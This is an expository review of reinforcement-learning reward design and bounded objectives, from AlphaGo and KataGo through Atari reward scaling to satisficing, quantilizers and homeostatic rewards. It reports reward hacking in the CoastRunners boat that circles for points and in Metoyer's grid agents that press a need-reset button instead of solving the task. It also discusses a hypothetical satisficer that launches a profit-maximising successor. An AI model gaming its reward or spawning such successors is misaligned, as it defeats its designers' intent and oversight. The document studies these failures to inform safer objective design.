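Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) describe DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*. They first trained a network to predict human players' moves, then improved it through games against earlier versions of itself. In this second stage it learned only from results, with a reward of 0 on every move until the game ended, then 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The improved network won more than 80 per cent of its games against the network trained only to predict human moves.

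AlphaGo's reward is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. A move that wins with probability $p$ therefore has an average reward of $2p - 1$, so maximising the reward means maximising the chance of winning. Suppose one move wins 99 per cent of the time by half a point, and another wins 98 per cent of the time by twenty points. Their average rewards are 0.98 and 0.96, so AlphaGo would choose the first, even though its winning margin is 19.5 points smaller.

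In May 2017, AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the world's top player, by half a point, the smallest possible margin. VentureBeat's *Google's AlphaGo barely beat the top Go player because it avoids risks* (2017) quotes DeepMind's founder, Demis Hassabis, as saying that the program always takes the path to victory that it estimates is most certain. A program rewarded only for winning can also lose points for no benefit, because late in a game several moves may all be certain to win, and the reward does not favor the one that keeps the most points.

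This makes the margin of victory a poor measure of the program's strength. Okun, who reported from the match, writes that DeepMind had measured the version that played Ke Jie as three stones stronger than the one that beat Lee Sedol in 2016, meaning the older version needed three extra stones at the start to make the game even. David Silver, the project's lead researcher, cautioned that the figure might not convert directly into handicaps for human players. Professional players suggested this might be because AlphaGo tends to play slackly when ahead and may let its opponent catch up.

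The same reward caused a different problem when AlphaGo fell behind. In its fourth game against Lee Sedol, its chance of winning dropped and its play got much worse. Kierulf (2016), in *Wishful Thinking*, points to threats that Lee could easily refute and that cost AlphaGo points or later opportunities. A person who is losing usually tries to stay close in case the opponent makes a mistake. AlphaGo's reward gave no credit for staying close unless that raised its estimated chance of winning.

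### Adding a limited reward for score

Morandin, Amato and colleagues explain in *SAI* that rewarding a Go program for the difference in points, rather than for winning, makes it weaker. Go programs choose moves by averaging over many possible continuations, so a small chance of a huge win can outweigh a near-certain win by half a point.

KataGo, an open-source program that Wu (2019) introduced in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, adds a limited reward for points to the reward for winning. If $x$ is the final margin, positive for a win and negative for a loss, KataGo maximises the average of

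$$u(x) = \operatorname{sign}(x) + c\,\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\!\left(\frac{x - x_0}{b}\right).$$

The first term is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The second rises with the margin but stays between $-c$ and $c$. The weight $c$ was 0.5 for the first two days of training and 0.4 afterwards. The board width $b$ is 19 on a full-sized board, and $x_0$ is the margin the network predicts from the current position.

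The table applies three rewards to the two moves above and to a third, reckless move, assuming that every loss is by half a point, KataGo's expected winning margin is 10 points, and $c$ is 0.5.

| Move | Win or loss only | Points | KataGo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins 99% of the time by half a point | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.83 |
| Wins 98% of the time by 20 points | 0.96 | 19.6 | 1.11 |
| Wins 30% of the time by 100 points | −0.40 | 29.7 | −0.38 |

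The win-only reward favours the first move, the points reward favours the gamble, and KataGo's reward favours the comfortable win. With $c$ at 0.5, KataGo's reward is above 0.5 for any win and below −0.5 for any loss, so a loss always scores lower than a win, whatever the margin. KataGo will still give up some chance of winning for more points. In this example, it would choose the twenty-point move as long as that move won more than about 86 per cent of the time.

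Wu re-centres the curve at the start of each search by setting $x_0$ to the newly predicted margin. The curve is steepest at $x_0$, so the program always has an incentive to gain the next few points. If $x_0$ stayed at zero, a player 40 points ahead would gain less than a fifth as much from one more point as a player in a level game. Far from $x_0$ the curve is nearly flat, so unlikely large gains and losses have little influence. Wu's stated purpose was to make KataGo more useful for playing with a handicap and for analysing human games, where a reviewer wants to know which move was best even when every move wins.

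KataGo also learns to predict the final margin and who will own each point on the board. These predictions are separate from the reward. They help the network identify which part of the board led to a loss, information that the result alone doesn't provide. In Wu's test runs, they noticeably sped up learning.

Morandin and colleagues kept the reward as a win or a loss and changed the question the program asks. Their network estimates the chance of winning if the player also received $x$ bonus points, as

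$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\alpha + x)}},$$

where $\alpha$ is the player's expected lead and $\beta$ measures how settled the game is. A program that is ahead then averages $\rho$ over a range of imaginary penalties, up to one that would make the game even.

With a lead of 20 points and a $\beta$ of 0.2, a move that adds 5 points raises the actual chance of winning from 98.2 to 99.3 per cent, a difference that errors in the estimate could easily hide. The same move raises the average chance of winning over penalties of 0 to 20 points from 83 to 92 per cent. The program therefore has a clear reason to keep its points, although it considers only chances of winning. Morandin and colleagues tried the method on a small seven-by-seven board.

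### Clipping Atari scores

An Atari agent can use the game's score as its reward, but the scale of scores varies widely between games. According to *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* (2023), the highest returns range from 10 in Surround to 89 million in Video Pinball. A neural network's weights change in proportion to its errors, so a learning rate that suits one of these games won't work in the other.

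*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) introduced DQN, which combines Q-learning with a neural network. Because score scales differ between games, rewards were clipped during training, with every positive reward set to 1, every negative reward set to −1, and zeros left unchanged. One algorithm could then learn seven different games with the same settings. The paper notes that clipping also prevents the agent from distinguishing large rewards from small ones.

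In *Observe and Look Further*, Pohlen, Piot and colleagues (2018) illustrate the problem with reward clipping using a simple bowling game, which consists of a single throw and gives a point for each pin. After clipping, knocking over one pin earns as much as knocking over all ten, so any policy that always hits at least one pin is optimal. In Ms. Pac-Man, a ghost can be worth 1,600 points, but an agent trained on clipped rewards values it no more than a single pellet. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) describes clipping as making the reward partially observable, because the agent cannot distinguish a reward of 1 from a reward of 1,000.

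Clipping rewards leaves the objective open-ended, because the agent can always gain by collecting rewards more often. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) observes that this behavior happens to fit the design of many Atari games, in which a player who keeps hitting things generally does well.

Researchers still use reward clipping. *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026) trains its Atari agent on rewards of −1, 0 and 1 but reports results as in-game scores. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview, says clipping is often acceptable for learning robust behaviour but is not the same as optimising the original score.

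### Rescaling what the network predicts

The alternative is to leave the rewards unchanged and change the numbers that the network has to fit. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) does this with *Pop-Art*, which keeps a running average $\mu$ and spread $\sigma$ of the returns that the network is learning to predict. The network outputs a normalised number $g$, and the prediction is $\sigma g + \mu$.

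Changing $\mu$ and $\sigma$ would change every prediction, including those that were already right. Pop-Art prevents this by adjusting the network's last layer at the same time. Suppose $\mu$ is 50, $\sigma$ is 10 and the network outputs 2 for some state, which represents a return of 70. The agent then discovers a part of the game with much higher scores, and $\mu$ rises to 200 and $\sigma$ to 100. Pop-Art changes the last layer so that the output for the same state becomes −1.3, which still represents a return of $100 \times (-1.3) + 200 = 70$. Because the conversion back to real points is exact, the best policy stays the same.

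Van Hasselt and colleagues measured the size of the corrections the network received in 57 games. Excluding the most extreme games, typical sizes varied across games by a factor of more than a million with raw rewards, almost 10,000 with clipping, and less than 100 with Pop-Art. An agent with Pop-Art scored at least as well as the clipped agent in 32 of the 57 games, and in Ms. Pac-Man it learned to hunt ghosts.

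The Pop-Art agent did worse than the clipped agent in some other games, such as Time Pilot. There it learned to shoot a mothership quickly, which earns many points and leads to the next level. The clipped agent ignored the mothership, shot at anything that moved, and scored more in the long run. Both agents used a discount factor of 0.99, so they looked only a dozen or so seconds ahead. With such a short horizon, the clipped reward led to safer play, even though it matched the game's score less closely.

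The benefit is larger when one network has to play every game. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) trained a single agent on all 57 games and expressed each score as a percentage of human performance.

| Training | Median score with clipping | Median score without clipping |
|---|---|---|
| Standard algorithm | About 60% | Close to 0% |
| With Pop-Art | 110% | 101% |

Normalisation solves only some problems of reward scale. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) multiplied all the rewards in a small game called Catch by 1,000, which leaves the best policy unchanged. The standard algorithm's score fell from 0.993 to 0.002, while the version with Pop-Art normalisation scored 0.996. When the rewards were divided by 1,000 instead, both versions played about as badly as a random player.

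Pohlen and colleagues compress the predicted returns with a curve. In place of a return $z$, their network learns

$$h(z) = \operatorname{sign}(z)\left(\sqrt{|z|+1} - 1\right) + 0.01\,z .$$

To update a prediction, the algorithm converts the network's estimate for the next state back into points, discounts it, adds the new reward, and compresses the result again. *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes this as the dominant way of training Atari agents on unclipped rewards.

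Pohlen and colleagues prove that the compression does not change the best policy if nothing in the game is random. Since $h$ is increasing, a larger return remains larger after compression. The proof fails when there is randomness, because the network then learns an average of compressed returns. For example, suppose one action always earns 30 and another has a 40 per cent chance of earning 100 and otherwise earns nothing. The second action earns 40 on average, but $h(30)$ is 4.9 and 40 per cent of $h(100)$ is 4.0, so the agent chooses the first.

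The original console is deterministic, but researchers now commonly add randomness so that agents cannot memorise a sequence of moves. In *Optimistic Policy Regularization*, the game has a 25 per cent chance at each step of repeating the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one.

DreamerV3, from Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, uses a stronger compression, the *symmetric logarithm*:

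$$\operatorname{symlog}(x) = \operatorname{sign}(x)\,\ln(|x|+1).$$

It is close to $x$ for small numbers and grows very slowly for large ones.

| Original number | Clipped | $h$ | Symlog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 1 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 1,600 | 1 | 55 | 7.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 10,999 | 13.8 |

Used alone, the symmetric logarithm would distort the value of gambles even more than $h$ does. A network that learned the average of the compressed returns would value the 40 per cent chance of 100 at 5.3 points. Hafner and colleagues avoid this for rewards and returns by having the network predict probabilities over a row of possible values, or *bins*. The symmetric logarithm determines only the spacing of the bins, which are close together near zero and far apart at the extremes. The outermost bins are at about plus and minus 485 million, well beyond the best Video Pinball score.

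DreamerV3 makes a prediction by multiplying each bin's value, in real points, by its probability and adding the results. If 40 per cent of the probability is on 100 and the rest is on 0, it predicts 40. Training updates depend on the probabilities, not on the size of the bin values, so huge returns do not cause huge updates.

DreamerV3 also divides returns by their typical range before using them to adjust the policy, unless that range is below 1. Dividing by a constant does not normally change which policy is best, but DreamerV3 gives a small bonus for varied actions. Smaller returns make this bonus count for more, so the scaling affects how much the agent explores.

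DreamerV3 used the same settings to learn more than 150 tasks, including Atari games, simulated robot control and the building game Minecraft. The Minecraft task has a definite end, a diamond that the player reaches by finding or making 12 items in order. Every DreamerV3 agent that Hafner and colleagues trained on this task found diamonds without human examples. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) still treats the method as representative of agents that learn by predicting their environment.

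| Method | What it transforms | Effect on the best policy |
|---|---|---|
| Clipping | Each reward | Can change it |
| Pop-Art | The scale and offset of predicted returns | None |
| Value rescaling with $h$ | Predicted returns | None in a deterministic game; can change it in a random one |
| Symlog with bins | The spacing of the bins | None |

### The boat that never finished

All these methods rely on the assumption that more points mean better play. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a game, CoastRunners, where that was false. Most people think the goal of CoastRunners is to finish a boat race quickly and ahead of the others, but the game gives points only for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI assumed that a high score would reflect good racing.

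The trained agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap to arrive just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but it still scored on average 20 per cent higher than human players, and higher than any boat could by completing the course normally.

Clipping each reward would not have stopped the circling, because the boat earns its points from many small rewards. Capping the total score at a good finisher's level would only have made circling and racing equally valuable, as with the warehouse robot's barcode trick. Giving a reward of 1 only for crossing the finish line would have made circling worthless, but the reward would have been sparse.

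A designer can guide such a boat safely with *potential-based shaping*. The designer chooses a function $\Phi$ that measures progress, such as the fraction of the course completed, and adds to each step's reward

$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $s$ and $s'$ are the states before and after the step. Over an episode of $T$ steps, the discounted payments add up to $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$. If the designer sets $\Phi$ to zero at the end of the race, the total is $-\Phi(s_0)$ whatever the boat does. The payments tell a beginner at once which way to go, but they cannot change which policy is best. A boat that circles back to its starting point has made no progress, and the payments along the way cancel.

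DeepMind (2020) uses CoastRunners as an example of shaping that lacks this property. The boat gains points when it hits a target and does not lose them when the target reappears. DeepMind describes the targets as a shaping reward on the way to finishing the race, while OpenAI describes them as the way the game kept score, but the effect on the boat is the same in both cases.

### Shaped reward in Dota 2

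In the strategy game Dota 2, two teams of five heroes fight to destroy each other's base. A match usually lasts more than half an hour, and the result alone gives little information about which of thousands of actions mattered. OpenAI therefore trained its agents with rewards for events during the match as well as for winning.

*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes two ways OpenAI balanced these rewards. The first was to weight them according to the time in the game. Heroes become far more powerful as a match goes on, so late events involve much larger rewards than early ones. Without this weighting, training would concentrate on the end of the match and neglect the opening, much as a robot's stumble dominates a quadratic cost.

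The second concerns the sharing of rewards among teammates. If $\rho_i$ is the reward from hero $i$'s own actions and $\bar\rho$ is the team's average, each hero receives

$$r_i = (1-\tau)\,\rho_i + \tau\,\bar\rho ,$$

where $\tau$, between 0 and 1, is called *team spirit*. Suppose one hero earns 10 and the other four earn nothing.

| Team spirit | The hero who earned it | Each teammate |
|---|---|---|
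| 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 7.6 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |

With no team spirit, a hero can easily learn which of its actions increased its reward, but it has no reason to help a teammate. With full team spirit, it benefits from anything that helps the team, but most of the changes in its reward come from other heroes' actions. The paper treats full team spirit as the real aim, since the whole team wins or loses together, and uses lower values to help the heroes learn.

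Some rewards go to every hero on the team and others only to the hero who acted. At full team spirit, a team reward of 1 gives each of the five heroes 1, or 5 in total, while an individual reward of 1 gives each hero 0.2, or 1 in total. The designers therefore have to allow for this factor of five when they compare team and individual reward weights.

OpenAI's designers modelled the event rewards loosely on potential-based shaping, but the paper says the guarantees of that method do not apply here. Weighting the rewards by time is enough to invalidate them. If a team gains something worth 1 early in a match and loses it later, when it counts for only 0.5, the gain and loss do not cancel and the team keeps a net reward of 0.5. The best policy for the combined reward can therefore differ from the best policy for winning.

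Designers who worry about that difference can multiply the shaping reward by a weight that falls to zero during training, so that only the reward for winning remains. If the weight falls too early, the agent receives only one signal per match before it can win often enough to learn from it. Changing the reward also makes the agent's learned predictions of future reward out of date. Tracey and colleagues blamed this problem when gradually tightening the reward for their plasma controllers brought no significant gain.

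## Objectives that state how much is enough

Unlike Go, most control tasks have no rule that defines how much is enough. The designer can write a sufficient level into the objective, or build an agent that looks for an acceptable option instead of the best one.

### Satisficing

The economist Herbert Simon used *satisficing* to mean choosing an option that meets a stated level, the *aspiration level*, without searching for the best. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi, 2026) gives the example of a person who stops looking for an apartment after finding one that is good enough. Simon's reason was that people have limited time and information, and considering another apartment requires more of both.

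Researchers usually study satisficing in the *multi-armed bandit*, a learning problem named after the slot machine. The agent repeatedly pulls one of several arms, and each arm pays 1 with a fixed probability that the agent doesn't know. Ordinary regret compares each pull's average earnings with those of the best arm. Michel and Ortner proposed counting only the shortfall below a level $S$ that the designer chooses. If arm $a$ earns $\mu_a$ on average, the shortfall regret after $T$ pulls is

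$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \max(S - \mu_{a_t},\, 0).$$

Take three arms that pay with probabilities of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8. The table gives the regret from a single pull.

| Arm | Ordinary regret | Shortfall, $S = 0.6$ | Shortfall, $S = 0.75$ | Shortfall, $S = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| Pays 0.7 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| Pays 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

An agent that pulls the 0.7 arm 1,000 times has an ordinary regret of 100. If $S$ is 0.6, its shortfall regret is zero, so it doesn't need to learn anything more to meet the objective.

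An agent that must find the best arm can never rule out that an arm with a poor record was just unlucky, so it has to keep trying such arms, and its regret grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of pulls. *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems* (2015) shows that a satisficing agent's regret can stay below a fixed number however long the run lasts, if the agent accepts a small chance of being wrong about its arm. Satisficing can also make very bad runs rarer. With standard algorithms such as Thompson sampling, the chance that losses grow in proportion to the number of pulls $T$ falls no faster than $1/T$. *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits* (2024) gives an algorithm that keeps the average shortfall regret constant and makes such large losses much less likely.

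Tamatsukuri and Takahashi (2018), in *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret*, analyse a satisficing rule that fits on one line. If the agent has pulled arm $i$ a total of $n_i$ times, for an average reward of $\bar r_i$, it next pulls the arm with the highest value of

$$n_i\,(\bar r_i - S).$$

Suppose the agent has pulled the three arms 10, 20 and 5 times, and each arm's average reward so far equals its true average.

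| Level $S$ | Value of the 0.5 arm | Value of the 0.7 arm | Value of the 0.8 arm | Next pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −1 | 2 | 1 | The 0.7 arm |
| 0.75 | −2.5 | −1 | 0.25 | The 0.8 arm |
| 0.9 | −4 | −4 | −0.5 | The 0.8 arm |

With a threshold of 0.6, the agent stays with the 0.7 arm, because that arm is good enough and the agent has tried it more often. With a threshold of 0.9, no arm is good enough, and the rule favours the arm with the smallest product of pulls and shortfall. Each further pull of the 0.8 arm lowers its value by about 0.1, so the agent returns to the other arms after about 35 pulls. In the long run, it gives the best arm only 57 per cent of its pulls and the worst arm 14 per cent.

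Tamatsukuri and Takahashi prove that the rule eventually settles on an arm above $S$ if there is one. They also prove that its ordinary regret stays finite if $S$ is halfway between the best arm and the second best, here 0.75. The second proof uses approximations, which they checked by simulation. Setting $S$ is the hard part, because an agent that knew the halfway point would already know a good deal about the arms. If $S$ is 0.6, the agent may lose 0.1 per pull forever, and if $S$ is 0.9, it never settles. Of the two fixed pressure targets in the DIII-D plasma experiments, one was similarly too low and the other too high.

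Shinriki and colleagues found in simulations that adjusting an unattainable target level based on evidence reduced regret. This helps an agent whose initial target is too high, but an agent that also raised its target whenever it found something better would be maximising again.

### Aiming for a stated total

A satisficer accepts any result above its threshold, however large. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) describes agents that aim for a total within a range that has both a lower and an upper limit. The designer chooses what to measure and which average totals are acceptable. With several measurements, the acceptable totals can describe a whole task, such as buying ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, for at most one euro each. The agent doesn't maximise any of these measurements or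 combine them into a single score.

The method needs a model of the environment that gives the probability of every outcome. It passes the target forward from step to step. Suppose a robot should bring in an average of 10 kilos of apples and is considering the north orchard, where rain and dry weather are equally likely. Two reference policies, one lazy and one thorough, define the range of what it can achieve there.

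| | Lazy policy | Thorough policy | Robot's new target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 2 kg | 8 kg | 6.5 kg |
| Dry | 6 kg | 16 kg | 13.5 kg |
| Average | 4 kg | 12 kg | 10 kg |

The target of 10 lies three quarters of the way from 4 to 12. Once the robot has seen the weather, it aims three quarters of the way between the two policies for that weather, so the average is exactly 10. It repeats the calculation at every later decision. Dima and colleagues prove that this keeps the target achievable, and computing time grows in proportion to the number of possible transitions.

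Usually many policies meet the target. The robot could go to a different orchard, or pick slowly all day instead of quickly for an hour. Dima and colleagues treat this freedom as the main advantage of not maximising, because it lets the agent prefer cautious actions. They propose several rules of thumb for doing so.

The guarantee covers only the average. If one orchard yields at least 14 kilos and another at most 6, the robot can toss a coin to decide whether to bring in 14 kilos or 6, which meets the target of 10 on average even though the robot never brings in 10. The guarantee also depends on the model's accuracy. If the real trees bear twice as many apples as the model predicts, the average will be wrong and the method will not correct it.

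### Sampling from the best of a trusted distribution

In 2016 Jessica Taylor proposed limiting how hard an agent searches, without setting a target for the result. The designer starts from a distribution of actions that people already trust, such as the plans experienced workers would make. A *quantilizer* ranks these actions by expected return, keeps the best fraction $q$ (the top 10% when $q = 0.1$), and picks one of them at random. A smaller $q$ makes it behave more like a maximiser.

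The attraction is a guarantee about harms that the designer has not thought of. Let $p(a)$ be the probability of action $a$ under the trusted distribution. The best actions have a total probability of $q$, so sampling among them alone means dividing their probabilities by $q$ and giving every other action zero. The quantilizer's probability $Q(a)$ therefore never exceeds $p(a)/q$. If action $a$ does an expected harm of $h(a)$, which cannot be negative, then

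$$\sum_a Q(a)\,h(a) \;\le\; \sum_a \frac{p(a)}{q}\,h(a) \;=\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a p(a)\,h(a).$$

The expected harm is at most $1/q$ times that of the trusted distribution, and the calculation never uses the values of $h$.

Suppose one in 1,000 of the workers' plans involves stacking boxes in front of a fire exit, and that plan is the fastest. A robot that maximises speed blocks the exit every time. A quantilizer blocks it once in 100 runs with $q = 0.1$, once in 10 with $q = 0.01$, and every time with $q = 0.001$.

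A quantilizer's guarantee is only as good as its trusted distribution. With $q = 0.1$, a harm that has a one in 1,000 chance under that distribution can rise to one in 100, which may no longer be tolerable. The guarantee also depends on what counts as one action. A quantilizer that chooses a complete plan makes any plan at most $1/q$ times as likely as it was under the trusted distribution. If it makes five decisions in a row, each with $q = 0.1$, it can make a particular sequence of decisions 100,000 times as likely. Choosing complete plans avoids this compounding, but few designers have a trusted distribution of complete plans for a long and unfamiliar task.

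### Can a satisficer turn into a maximiser?

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher in AI safety, objected that a satisficer has no reason to avoid becoming a maximiser. Suppose a program has to earn an expected $1,000 and can write and launch other programs. It could launch a profit maximiser with expected earnings of $50,000, which would be acceptable because it exceeds the target. The objection would be stronger against an agent rewarded for its probability of reaching the target, since a maximiser might be more likely to reach it.

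The argument shows that nothing in the objective counts against launching the maximiser, but not that a satisficer will launch it. That depends on how the agent chooses among acceptable options. An agent that takes the first acceptable option it finds may well come across an ordinary job first. One that prefers the least effort might launch the maximiser if doing so takes only a short program and a single command. The objection does not apply to an agent that can only pull bandit arms or set a heater.

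An upper limit solves only part of the problem. An aspiration-based agent whose average earnings must fall between $900 and $1,100 cannot launch the maximiser with certainty, because that would earn $50,000. But it could launch the maximiser with a probability of 2 per cent and otherwise earn nothing, for an average of exactly $1,000. Preventing this gamble requires a further rule in favour of caution.

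If the people behind the trusted distribution would launch such a program once in a million times, a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ launches it at most once in 10,000 times. A designer can also charge the agent for whatever its successors use and damage. Launching the maximiser is then no longer a cheap way to earn $1,000, but only if the charges cover the damage it does.

### Rewarding the reduction of a need

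Animals regulate many quantities that can be too high as well as too low, such as body temperature and blood sugar. Keramati and Gutkin turned this into a theory of reward. An animal has a *set point* for its internal state, and its *drive* $D$ measures how far it is from that point. As *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024) sets out, the *homeostatic reward* for a step is proportional to the fall in drive:

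$$r_{t+1} = \beta\,(D_t - D_{t+1}), \qquad D \ge 0.$$

Let $\beta$ be 1, and let the drive be the square of the distance from the set point. An animal that is three units of food short has a drive of 9. The first unit it eats lowers the drive to 4 and gives a reward of 5. The second gives a reward of 3, and the third gives 1. A fourth takes the animal past its set point and gives a reward of −1.

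As with the plasma-height reward on EXL-50U, the intermediate drives cancel when the rewards are added up, leaving a total of $D_0 - D_T$ over an episode. This total can never exceed the starting drive, which is 9 in this example. Renewed hunger does not raise the cap, because the animal loses reward as its hunger grows and regains it only by eating. Discounting does not raise the cap either. It makes later relief worth less, so every step spent away from the set point slightly reduces the total. This is why Keramati and Gutkin could prove that discounting favours the shortest path back to the set point.

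*Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) writes the same problem as minimising the expected distance from the set point. This differs from an aspiration about averages, because the coin toss between 6 and 14 kilos of apples meets an average target of 10 but always lands 4 kilos away from a set point of 10.

### An agent that could reset its own needs

A homeostatic reward should be hard to abuse, since its cap leaves so little to gain. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) tested this in DoorKey, a small simulated grid where an agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. The agent earned a reward of $1 - 0.9\,t/640$ for reaching the goal at step $t$.

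Metoyer added a homeostatic reward to encourage the agent along the way. The agent had three needs: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need started at 0.5 and grew slowly at every step, to a maximum of 1, until the agent relieved it. The drive was the sum of the three squared needs, so it started at $3 \times 0.25 = 0.75$, and the agent could earn no more than 0.75 from relief in an episode.

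In half of the runs, Metoyer turned an action that normally does nothing into a reset button that set all three needs to zero and rewarded the agent for the reduction. Metoyer trained the agents with PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, for two million steps per run. In some settings, PPO rescaled its updates within each batch of experience, a common practice called normalisation.

| Task | Growth of each need per step | Normalisation | Runs solved with the button | Runs solved without it |
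|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 1/160 | On | 1 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/160 | Off | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | On | 1 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | Off | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| KeyCorridor | 1/160 | On | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

The agents solved DoorKey in 2 of 80 runs with the button and in 71 of 80 without it. KeyCorridor is a similar task that ends with picking up a ball.

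The agents with the button pressed it on only 6 to 27 per cent of steps, depending on the setting. An agent choosing at random among its seven actions would press it on 14 per cent. The agents' other choices also stayed close to random. They picked up the key in most episodes but opened the door in only about one in six. The needs stayed low throughout, and the agents collected 93 to 96 per cent of the cap.

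Solving the task would have earned the agents much more reward. Metoyer proves that no policy can earn more than 0.75 in an episode that never reaches the goal, however it uses the button. The shortest solution in DoorKey typically takes 17 steps, and the goal reward alone is then worth about 0.83 at the discount factor of 0.99. Metoyer also computed complete returns for solving paths in 200 sampled layouts of each task. With the button available, the best path earned at least 1.46 in every layout and included one or two presses on the way to the goal, so a perfect agent would have both used the button and solved the task. This comparison is not a general proof, because it uses sampled layouts and assumes an agent that sees the whole grid. Even so, the trained agents earned less than half of the available return.

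The objective's best policy did what the designer wanted, so the objective was not at fault in the usual sense. Metoyer's explanation is that an almost random agent with a button already collects nearly all the relief there is. Each press brings relief immediately, while the agent rarely reaches the goal, so the small, frequent rewards obscure the signal from the goal. The training records fit this explanation, though Metoyer did not test it directly. Nearly every agent reached the goal by chance at some point, typically within the first 30,000 steps, but few had even partly learned the way there before failing.

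Charging for each press restored the task. These runs used DoorKey with slowly growing needs and normalisation on.

| Cost of one press | Runs solved | Typical share of steps spent pressing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0% |
| No button | 20 of 20 | – |

In a simplified version of the grid, the best policy stops using the button once the penalty per press exceeds about 0.011. A penalty of 0.01, just below this threshold, hardly helped. Raising it to 0.1 solved the problem completely. Metoyer had predicted that 0.1 would not be enough, and reports that 9 of 23 such advance predictions failed.

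Agents that received only the reward for reaching the goal solved DoorKey in 11 of 20 runs, so a relief signal that the agent could trigger for itself with a button was worse than none. Without the button, the signal helped. Agents whose needs never grew learned about as fast as those whose needs did, which suggests that the benefit came from rewarding the agent once for each useful step, not from the growing needs.

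Some agents failed even without a button. The nine that failed in the third row of the earlier table had learned to pick up the key repeatedly, which relieved one need while the other two stayed high. This habit also gave a lower return than solving the task. When needs grew twice as fast again, agents with the habit had an average return of −0.94, while every sampled layout had a solving path with a return of at least 0.97. By the end of training in KeyCorridor, only one agent in 80 still picked up the key repeatedly, and it solved the task anyway.

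These results come from two small grid tasks and one learning algorithm, with a button that was always within reach. They still refute the idea that a low cap makes a reward safe from misuse during training. The cap limits the reward from misuse, but a learning algorithm can converge on a small, easy reward and miss a larger one.

### Do agents keep to a target?

In *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing*, Pihlakas (2024) built a set of tests to see whether agents can learn that too much of a good thing is bad, without the shortcut that Metoyer's agents had. Pihlakas argues that human needs mostly have this form, and that a bounded objective lowers the stakes of optimisation and weakens the incentive for extreme actions. Needs also do not substitute for each other. For example, no amount of food makes up for a lack of water.

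The tests take place on a five-by-five grid. In the simplest one, more food is always better. In the homeostasis test, the agent can sense how full it is and loses points for being too hungry or too full. Pihlakas trained several standard algorithms for about a million steps each and tested them on new layouts. GPT-4o mini, a language model, played one practice episode with the rewards visible and then one test episode without them.

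| Agent | Unlimited food | Food with a target | Food and drink with targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 0.85 | −90.75 | −181.76 |
| DQN, simplest network | 19.88 | −90.68 | −182.10 |
| PPO, simplest network | 6.14 | −92.28 | −184.48 |
| GPT-4o mini | 19.95 | −92.75 | −185.50 |
| Hand-written rules | 19.90 | 8.20 | 16.12 |

DQN and GPT-4o mini gathered unlimited food about as well as the hand-written rules did. Given a target, they did no better than an agent moving at random. The task is easy, since a few rules can get a positive score. When Pihlakas used the same layout for training and testing, DQN's score with one target rose to −72.91, which is still very poor. Average scores do not show whether an agent ate too much or too little, and GPT-4o mini had only one trial.

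In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) removed the grid and tested language models over 100 steps. At each step, the model read its current level and replied with how much to consume. The level also drifted at random. The model could correct a low level by consuming more, but could correct a high one only by waiting. Pihlakas and Kuriakose ran GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku ten times on each test.

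With one target, both models mostly succeeded, and they waited when waiting was right. With two independent targets, both often failed, usually after a good start. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept both levels near their targets of 100 for the first few steps, then began to overconsume one resource. From step 31 it took 15 units, then 20, 25, 30 and 35, and it kept increasing the amount with few interruptions. By the end it was taking more than 300 units at a time, and that resource's level was 10,978 above its target, while the other level stayed within a few units of its own.

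Another test had no targets but gave diminishing returns. The model could gather ten units per step, divided between two resources, and each unit was worth less the more of that resource it already had. The best plan was to keep the two totals about equal. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku started with a fairly even split, shifted towards one resource, and gathered only that resource from step 11. It finished with 1,076 units of that resource and 154 of the other. Telling the models explicitly that balance was beneficial improved the results but did not eliminate the failures.

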